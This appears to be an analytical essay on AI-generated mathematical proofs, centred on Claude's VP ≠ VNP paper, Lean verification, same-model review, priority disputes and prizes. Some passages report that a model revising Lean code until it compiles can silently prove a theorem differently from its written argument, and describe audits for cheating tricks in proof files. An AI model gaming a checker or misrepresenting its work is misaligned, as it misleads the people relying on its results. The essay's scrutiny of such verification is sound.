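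Nobody has reported an error like this in Anthropic's files, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists. The paper's main theorem is a lower bound on circuits for the permanent, which doesn't depend on the definition of VNP. If the Lean file states the bound correctly, the permanent is outside VP, and Valiant's old argument shows that it is in VNP regardless of what Claude wrote. OpenAI's separate proof also supports VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson, its bound is slightly weaker, with (log n)^(5/4) in the exponent where Anthropic's has (log n)^(4/3), but either is enough to settle the conjecture.

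Some mistakes in a formal statement are less dangerous. Xena gives some Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. The code still compiles, but any attempt to prove the statement would fail, so somebody would notice.

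Buzzard uses similar reasoning about the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalised with AI. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably make the list of groups wrong and the theorem false. A proof is weaker evidence of a correct statement when the theorem is that two classes differ, because most of the many ways to get the definitions wrong would still leave the classes different.

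### The Lean code and the 70 pages

A correct formal statement also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

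An AI model's Lean proof can differ from the written proof because the model revises the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the text. If a written step is wrong, the easiest way for the model to finish is to prove the theorem another way.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Another bound has a different formula and a different argument in Lean. The researchers don't say the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

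They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a task they rank as harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result is about all possible texts, so little follows from it about how hard it would be to compare one 70-page paper with its code. Similarly, programmers can often see that a particular loop will end, even though no method works for every program.

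The gap can be much wider than an extra derivative. Buzzard cites a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, as one of the roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. Its headline Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

*VP ≠ VNP over every field* is risky mainly for people who reuse part of its argument. Mathematicians often cite a lemma from the middle of a paper, but a correct main theorem doesn't guarantee that every lemma is correct as printed. Anyone citing a lemma from this paper should first find it in the Lean code or check its written proof themselves.

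### Kevin Buzzard's audit of the Fermat proof

Anthropic did ask Buzzard to examine Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He was a natural choice, since he was already leading a human effort to formalise the theorem. He explains on Xena that he ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

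He also looked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he asked an AI agent to flag every line that wasn't a definition or a proof, and it flagged roughly 100 of the 13.4 million. This is a clever way to search, because those lines are where someone could change how Lean reads everything else.

Buzzard audited the proof without reading its 13 million lines. He only needed to know what the theorem said, see the code compile and look for tricks. The theorem's statement was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib and a schoolchild can understand it. The VP ≠ VNP code is less than one percent as long, so it should be much easier to compile, but its auditor would need to know complexity theory well enough to notice a missing limit on degree.

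Buzzard refused to comment before the code had compiled. That is also part of vouching for something, and his endorsement is useful to Anthropic because he might withhold it.

### Review by other instances of the same model

Claude's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October had no such auditor. The paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), describes the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models." It adds that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. In an appendix, Anthropic says that no person is known to have checked the formal statement, though it kept the file short so that a reader could check it.

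Novaknown reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both told Science magazine that Lean "has formally verified their results." This is consistent with the paper, but the quoted phrase doesn't mention that the model had reviewed its own work.

Another instance of a model can be a useful reviewer because it starts without the author's train of thought, so it may catch a slip that the author kept reading past. But both instances learned from the same data and are likely to misunderstand the same things. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets a definition wrong in 2 files out of 100. Reviewers who miss one in ten of these mistakes would leave 0.2 bad files on average, but reviewers who share the author's misunderstanding and miss nine in ten would leave 1.8 and hardly be worth having. This worry also applies to the AI readers of the VP ≠ VNP statement if they were instances of Claude, as seems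 likely.

An author can reduce this risk with fairly little effort. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), whose result is far less famous than Valiant's conjecture, also has proofs from AI agents, some running on Claude and some on OpenAI's Codex. The agents reviewed each other's work across the two companies' models. The only human author then read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendices, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The repository also lists where the formal statements differ in form from the text.

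Volunteers did some of the same work for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Novaknown reports that Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, though he didn't compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers' claims were about a model of an ordinary computer. Eleven days later, he reported checks that closed the gap. Claude agents wrote the connecting argument, and Toledo notes in his records that approval by a reviewing agent "is not human approval."

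OpenAI also recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They took no payment and warned at the outset that "our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." Readers know who is examining OpenAI's proof, though nobody has promised to answer for it. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers for its own proof.

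### Human checks since 24 November

No named person seems to have published a check of the VP ≠ VNP statement in the twelve days after its release. As of 25 November, Naru News knew of no human check of the proof. On 3 December, Quanta Magazine described both companies' proofs as Lean-verified and mentioned no human check of either.

Specialists have looked at the paper. Fortnow describes its strategy in some detail, and Aaronson compares it with OpenAI's, though he begins the comparison with "From what little I understand so far". The comments 张 relays from New Scientist are about the theorem's importance. Tom Gur of Cambridge, for instance, thinks it goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

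The Riemann hypothesis proof got a public endorsement within a day. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, declared "full confidence" in it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches their checks to four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The first question, which remains open for VP ≠ VNP, was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a statement of it.

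It shouldn't be very hard to answer for VP ≠ VNP either. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains why most complexity classes are awkward to formalise. A proof must show that certain simple operations are quick on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, and showing this takes a lot of work even when it is obvious. The arithmetic circuits used to define VP and VNP avoid this problem because their size is just the number of operations. A complexity theorist who knows Lean could probably check the definitions in a few days, and that would increase confidence in the paper more than running the kernel again.

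### Whether Lean makes a responsible author unnecessary

Readers usually need a responsible author because they can't check everything themselves. If a biologist reports a measurement, everyone else depends on the biologist's honesty and care. Readers of the VP ≠ VNP paper don't have to depend on Claude in this way, since anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the Lean code. On this argument, the paper needs an accountable author less than almost any paper by a human.

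Aaronson's view that Lean certifies these results to a higher standard than journals do supports the argument, though he says he would be happy to hear from experts about real technical problems. The history of human proofs also supports his view. In 2015, László Babai announced a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Novaknown points out that 14 months passed before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. Babai was fully accountable as the author, but that didn't prevent the mistake.

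Gasarch is more cautious on Computational Complexity. He calls Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician best known for criticizing string theory, a "Lean-skeptic", and mentions the paper by Bastounis and colleagues alongside him. Gasarch himself worries that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what they intended. He thinks Lean has a good track record but is now in uncharted territory, and he predicts that people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write better versions.

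Aaronson and Bastounis disagree less than they seem to. Aaronson is defending the theorem, and Bastounis and his colleagues accept that a Lean proof shows it to be correct. They are warning about the written argument, which Aaronson doesn't say is free of errors. Only a wrong formal statement would affect the theorem itself, and a competent reader can check for one without being the paper's author.

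Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to relying on Lean at all. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says that he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say that he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Few mathematicians meet this respectable standard for all the theorems they use, and Lean seems a better authority than the people they trust instead. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted the authors and other people who, he hoped, had read them.

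Other critics think a proof needs human readers before it counts as one. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, return to a thesis they published with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their work. They conclude that posting a result is different from submitting it to this process. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from.

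The older thesis now looks wrong as a description of how people come to believe theorems. Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He believed the result before anyone had absorbed it. The critics have a stronger case about understanding, though a human check doesn't guarantee that either. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. He "had nothing" when his supervisor, Michael Sipser, then asked him for the intuition behind the proof.

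Mathematicians also manage without a responsible author when one dies. They keep using the theorems, and other people answer questions and correct mistakes in later books. This works because several people usually know the paper well by then. Claude's paper started with neither an accountable author nor such readers, which is unusual for an important theorem. Checking the proof in Lean makes up for most of this where correctness is concerned, but it doesn't replace an author's other work.

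### Citations, questions and corrections

Claude wrote the citations in the VP ≠ VNP paper, and nobody has publicly vouched for them. AI models have a poor record here. According to Novaknown, 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems on a list kept by Terence Tao turned out to be in earlier papers. Specialists had watched Valiant's conjecture for decades, so they could not have missed an earlier proof of it, but a lemma in the middle of the paper might still repeat someone's unpublished thesis. That person would have to complain to Anthropic, and a human would then have to judge the complaint.

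Answering questions is the job AI models can do best. Fortnow says that when he gets stuck in a proof, he sometimes asks authors, usually as a last resort, and that people can now ask an AI model for help. He asked Claude for a clearer version of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and got one. A reader of the VP ≠ VNP paper can do the same with any available Claude model, and will probably get a faster and more patient answer than most professors would give.

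If a sentence in the paper could mean two things, an author can say which was intended. Another Claude model explaining the paper can only interpret the text, much as a good graduate student would, and two models may interpret it differently. The internal model that wrote the paper might do no better if it no longer has a record of its work.

Anthropic says that it neither maintains the paper's repository nor accepts contributions to it. On GitHub, a reader who finds a mistake would normally propose a corrected file for the owner to adopt. Here, the reader can publish a correction elsewhere, but the official paper will stay as it is unless Anthropic decides to change it. Anthropic has every right to set these terms for free code, but they mean that nobody has agreed to fix even a misprint in a paper that many people will cite.

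Even a correct Lean proof needs some upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib change. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) warns that a proof may depend on a particular version of the library that others can't easily reproduce, and that longer proofs are more likely to break. Anyone who wants to confirm the theorem in ten years by running the 73,000 lines may have to recover the software versions from November 2026 or repair the code.

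Human authors don't always behave well either. Landymore reports that three days after releasing the Riemann hypothesis proof, Alpöge admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a "joke" and that the real length was about 60,000. It was a silly joke to make about the most important proof in decades, but readers knew who had made it, and he corrected it publicly.

### Sanctions

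Nobody can punish Claude the way universities and journals punish authors. A researcher who steals an idea or invents a result may lose a job, a grant or the trust of colleagues, and that risk makes people careful. Claude has none of these to lose. Anthropic could retrain or withdraw the model, but that would be more like repairing a faulty product than disciplining an author.

An embarrassing mistake in a famous paper would hurt Anthropic's reputation. Journals have little power over the company because it didn't submit the paper to one. Mathematicians could refuse to cite Anthropic's results or work with the company, as the Association for Human Mathematics has urged them to do with OpenAI, but a correct proof of Valiant's conjecture would be hard to ignore.

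Investors may have more power, because listed companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements about their products. Novaknown notes that the Riemann hypothesis proof came out the day after Anthropic's stock market listing, so the company was already public when it posted VP ≠ VNP. An honest mistake in a lemma would hardly justify a lawsuit, but a false claim that Claude had received little help might. An employee who knowingly wrote such a false claim could also lose their job, though readers don't know who wrote the repository's account of the help Claude received.

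## Priority, prizes and academic jobs

Universities can't hire or fire Claude, but people still need to know where the credit for *VP ≠ VNP over every field* belongs. Mathematicians, prize committees and universities all expect credit to belong to a person, and they use it to establish who proved a theorem first, award prizes and decide whom to hire.

### The order of the two proofs

OpenAI's proof appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元, which compared when the companies merged their files into their GitHub repositories. The merges took place at 1:43 and 5:30 p.m. San Francisco time on the same Monday.

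OpenAI says in its update log that it obtained the result on 6 November, 17 days before Anthropic's release. 新智元 reports that OpenAI gives no evidence for the date. In its README, OpenAI leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

OpenAI almost certainly had its own proof before it saw Anthropic's. Otherwise, it would have had to write 440,000 lines of Lean in 3 hours and 47 minutes, or about 1,900 lines a minute. Claude averaged about 850 lines a minute on its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and ran to 13.4 million lines. OpenAI's bound is also slightly weaker than Anthropic's, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had copied the proof. 张 adds that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

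None of this shows that OpenAI had finished by 6 November. The company may mean that its model produced a promising argument that day, or that Lean verified the full proof. Most mathematicians would count only a complete proof, since many promising arguments fail within a week.

OpenAI had been working on closely related problems for at least seven weeks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists "a cubic permanent–determinant lower bound" among the results the company released in October. Such a bound concerns how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an n×n matrix. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which becomes the determinant if b is changed to −b. For a 3×3 matrix, the smallest matrix that works is 7×7. A cubic bound presumably means that the size must grow at least as fast as n³.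 Aaronson points out that, by Anthropic's theorem, it must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

Claude's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, possibly this one. If Claude took an idea from it, OpenAI deserves some credit for Anthropic's proof, whichever company was first.

### What a date can prove

A repository timestamp is good evidence that certain files were public by a certain minute. Git, the software GitHub runs on, lets people put any date on their changes, but GitHub normally records the time of a merge itself, and outsiders soon have copies of the files.

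The timestamp doesn't show that the files were correct. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that within four days of its October release OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs, besides the three it withdrew, and they consider such repairs normal for research at this level. If someone posts a proof with a gap and fixes it a week later, other people have to decide which date counts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions protocols for revising and citing the papers, so that readers can at least say which version they mean. Lean helps more, because anyone can check whether the files from the first day compile. Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

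A private date proves nothing by itself, but OpenAI could have made its date checkable without revealing the proof. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676 by publishing jumbled letters that he later rearranged into the Latin for his law of springs. Today a company can post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it gives the same code. If OpenAI had posted the hash of its Lean files on 6 November, readers could now confirm that the files existed that day, and then compile them.

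Anthropic has relied on a private date too. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, record that OpenAI announced its proof in October, before Anthropic released its paper. In its provenance statement, Anthropic dates the discovery to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Each company has therefore published second once and supplied an earlier private date. If mathematicians accepted such dates, a company could keep a theorem secret for a year and still claim it when a rival published.

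The usual practice of deciding priority by public dates puts people who check their work before posting it at a disadvantage. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a statement on 8 September about his progress with Levent Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI announced its solution hours later. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that Buckmaster held back one result, about a version of the equations with weaker friction, because Lean hadn't finished verifying it. Posting it unchecked would have given it an earlier public date.

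A journal's received date is better evidence than a date in a company's log, because the editor who records it has no stake in who was first and the journal keeps the submitted manuscript. But the manuscript stays private until publication, so a rival can't know that they have already lost. Journals also record only the day, so if Anthropic and OpenAI had both submitted their papers to journals that Monday, the received dates would have been the same.

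Mathematicians would probably have been content to share credit if they had proved the result independently at about the same time. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved a theorem about memory-limited computation in the late 1980s. Regardless of which of them finished first, the theorem carries both their names, and they shared the 1995 Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science.

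### How people cite the two papers

Joint credit seems to be prevailing for VP ≠ VNP too. Fortnow credited only Anthropic in his post on Computational Complexity, though OpenAI's paper had been public for about 17 hours. About five hours later, Aaronson named both companies in order of release. By 29 November, William Gasarch was crediting "both Anthropic and OpenAI" in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Quanta Magazine headlined its item "Dual proofs". In the Czech technology outlet Root.cz, miho (2026) put OpenAI first and described the proofs as independent in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

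None of these writers mentions 6 November. Publishing on the same day as Anthropic was enough to give OpenAI a share of the credit, without the earlier date.

The date might have mattered more if Anthropic had taken longer. In his post, Gasarch half-jokingly suggests that 23 or 35 days without an improvement now counts as a long time. On that scale, a 17-day lead would be large, and OpenAI could have secured it just by publishing.

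### The Clay prize

Valiant's conjecture had no bounty, 新智元 notes, and it isn't one of the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers prizes. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so the institute has to decide who, if anyone, should be paid for a proof found with Claude. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision is pending, according to *Math*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

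Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains a version of the rules that Clay's board dated September 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A solution must meet three conditions before the institute will consider it:

- Publication: it has appeared in a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute with named editors and a listing in MathSciNet, the main index of mathematical publications.
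- Waiting period: at least two years have passed since that publication.
- Acceptance: mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

Alpöge's proof hasn't met the first condition, so the two-year wait hasn't started. If a journal published a readable version in January 2028, Clay couldn't pay anyone before January 2030. The institute can relax its requirements for the outlet if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a successful Lean check should make that advice easy to give.

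The third condition will be harder to meet. To judge acceptance, Clay can look at what independent researchers have written about a solution, conferences that discuss it, and awards it has won. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called Alpöge's announcement historic but said that the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but said that their principles, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold. Lean can show that the proof is correct, but only people can understand and accept it, which Aaronson expects to take years.

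Clay may give a prize to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. It would be simplest to give the whole prize to Alpöge, who had an early idea and steered the work. That would be a bit generous to him, but the rules don't require a winner to have done everything alone. Clay can also include earlier researchers if a solution depends crucially on their insights.

Alessandro Masullo may also have a rival claim. In a comment under Aaronson's post on the proof, Noah Snyder linked to an announcement about Masullo and wondered whether a human had proved the hypothesis months earlier, with about 2% as many pages. If Masullo's proof holds up, Clay will have to decide how much weight to give to who was first. If it can't determine who deserves credit for a solution, it may award no prize, and it will reconsider only if new information emerges and another two years pass.

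A proof with no human author would be even harder for Clay to handle. If Anthropic posted a proof of P ≠ NP under the byline "Claude · Anthropic", a human would have to rewrite and sign the paper to get it into a qualifying outlet, because most journals refuse AI authors. Clay would then have an eligible paper by someone who hadn't found the proof. Clay's rule about earlier insights is meant for such cases, but here the earlier author would be Claude.

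It's unclear whether Anthropic could collect the money instead. Clay's rules make "any person" eligible except certain insiders, whom they define using American tax law, which generally counts companies as persons. But the rules also mention heirs, which companies don't have. Claude isn't a person under either reading. I can't predict what a committee would do any better than anyone else can, but the easiest decision to defend would be for Clay to keep the money.

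Some people are already trying to win this prize as a group. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, mentioned on Aaronson's blog a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP. If the search succeeds, everyone who lent an agent may claim a share of the prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

### Other awards

The obvious award for Claude's paper is the Gödel Prize. It goes to papers that have appeared in a refereed journal, so the publishers' ban on AI authors would make Claude's paper ineligible. A best-paper award at a conference such as STOC has the same problem, because the conference has to accept the paper first.

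A committee could instead reward the people who built the model. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But they had designed AlphaFold for that problem, whereas Claude is a general model that its builders did not design specifically to prove VP ≠ VNP.

Valiant, who posed the question of whether VP equals VNP, won the 2010 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, partly for his work on the complexity of algebraic computation. So far, he has received far more recognition for posing the question than anyone has for answering it.

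### Hiring

Four days before Anthropic released the paper, Fortnow wrote about how universities should assess theorists now that AI can prove theorems (Fortnow and Gasarch, *How Will We Judge?*, 2026). He worries that departments may end up rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He also thinks the trouble began before AI, when young researchers learned to publish many small papers because committees count them. As department chair, he asked each candidate to pick one paper for the committee to read, and he isn't sure everyone read it.

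Most of the evidence committees use is getting worse. Alphabetical bylines never showed who did what. Disclosures of AI use could help, but Fortnow expects people to write them carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once a job depends on them. Recommendation letters were already so inflated that readers had to infer the writer's real opinion, and now many seem to be AI-generated.

Fortnow recommends a statement that a group of theory faculty wrote in response to a report from a working group at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. The faculty propose that a committee consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, along with any number of earlier ones. They also propose that the committee test how thoroughly the candidate understands those works, for example with a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the mathematics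 at a blackboard and answers questions.

The limit of three removes most of the benefit of using AI to produce papers in bulk. The test of understanding deals with authorship indirectly. A candidate who signed an AI model's proof without following it would do badly at the blackboard, while one who had spent months mastering it could do well. But a department can't tell from a chalk talk whether the candidate found the idea, and a candidate could use an AI model to prepare. A department that wants to hire people with original ideas will still have to rely mainly on work from before July 2026, and fewer candidates will have any each year.

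The cut-off date affects younger researchers who worked on Valiant's conjecture more than older ones. A professor with twenty years of papers on arithmetic circuits can still point to all of them, but a student who began a thesis on lower bounds in 2025 may have published nothing by July 2026, and now has to explain why the remaining steps towards the conjecture are still interesting.

Claude's byline is better for these researchers than a human's in one way, because nobody competing with them for a job has VP ≠ VNP on their CV. If Anthropic had put one of its mathematicians' names on the paper, that person would. Claude's byline also means that no author gets the grants, invitations and students that usually follow a breakthrough.

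In principle, that leaves the follow-up questions open to everyone, but the companies can start on them immediately. On 24 November, the day after the two proofs appeared, OpenAI settled another big question about arithmetic circuits. It had shown in October that two n×n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^2.25 operations, and it now proved that no arithmetic circuit can do better. Gasarch, who was with his family for Thanksgiving at the time, had been waiting to see whether anyone would improve on the exponent 2.25. He writes that it had never occurred to him that someone might prove it optimal.

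### Credit for explaining the proof

Researchers can still earn credit by making an AI proof understandable. Ryan O'Donnell, like Kintali, quickly posted a simpler version of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the Fortnow and Gasarch post on the refutation, Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's paper. Theorists who follow this advice will learn the proof from O'Donnell and may cite him more often than they cite either company.

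OpenAI encourages this division of labour. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, it describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study the results. Scientists who analyse data normally publish their own papers on it. But it's odd to call a paper raw data and also record the day one obtained the theorem. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Terence Tao called AI proofs that nobody understands "toxic waste" on the Hard Fork podcast.

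An explanation earns more credit when more of it is new. In the early 1990s, several computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. Irit Dinur later found a very different and much simpler proof, and won the 2019 Gödel Prize for it. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow calls hers the most famous case of a better version of a proof. If a human finds a similarly simple proof of VP ≠ VNP, a prize committee could honour it without having to decide anything about Claude.

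An expositor who only fills in details should expect less credit. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote book-length accounts of it, but Clay offered the prize to Perelman alone in 2010, and he turned it down. Two of the expositors, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, had called their account "a complete proof" in its title. After colleagues objected that this claimed too much, they changed the title to name Perelman and Richard Hamilton, whose methods Perelman had used. Claude is unlikely to object if an expositor claims too much credit for its proof, so referees will have to raise the objection.
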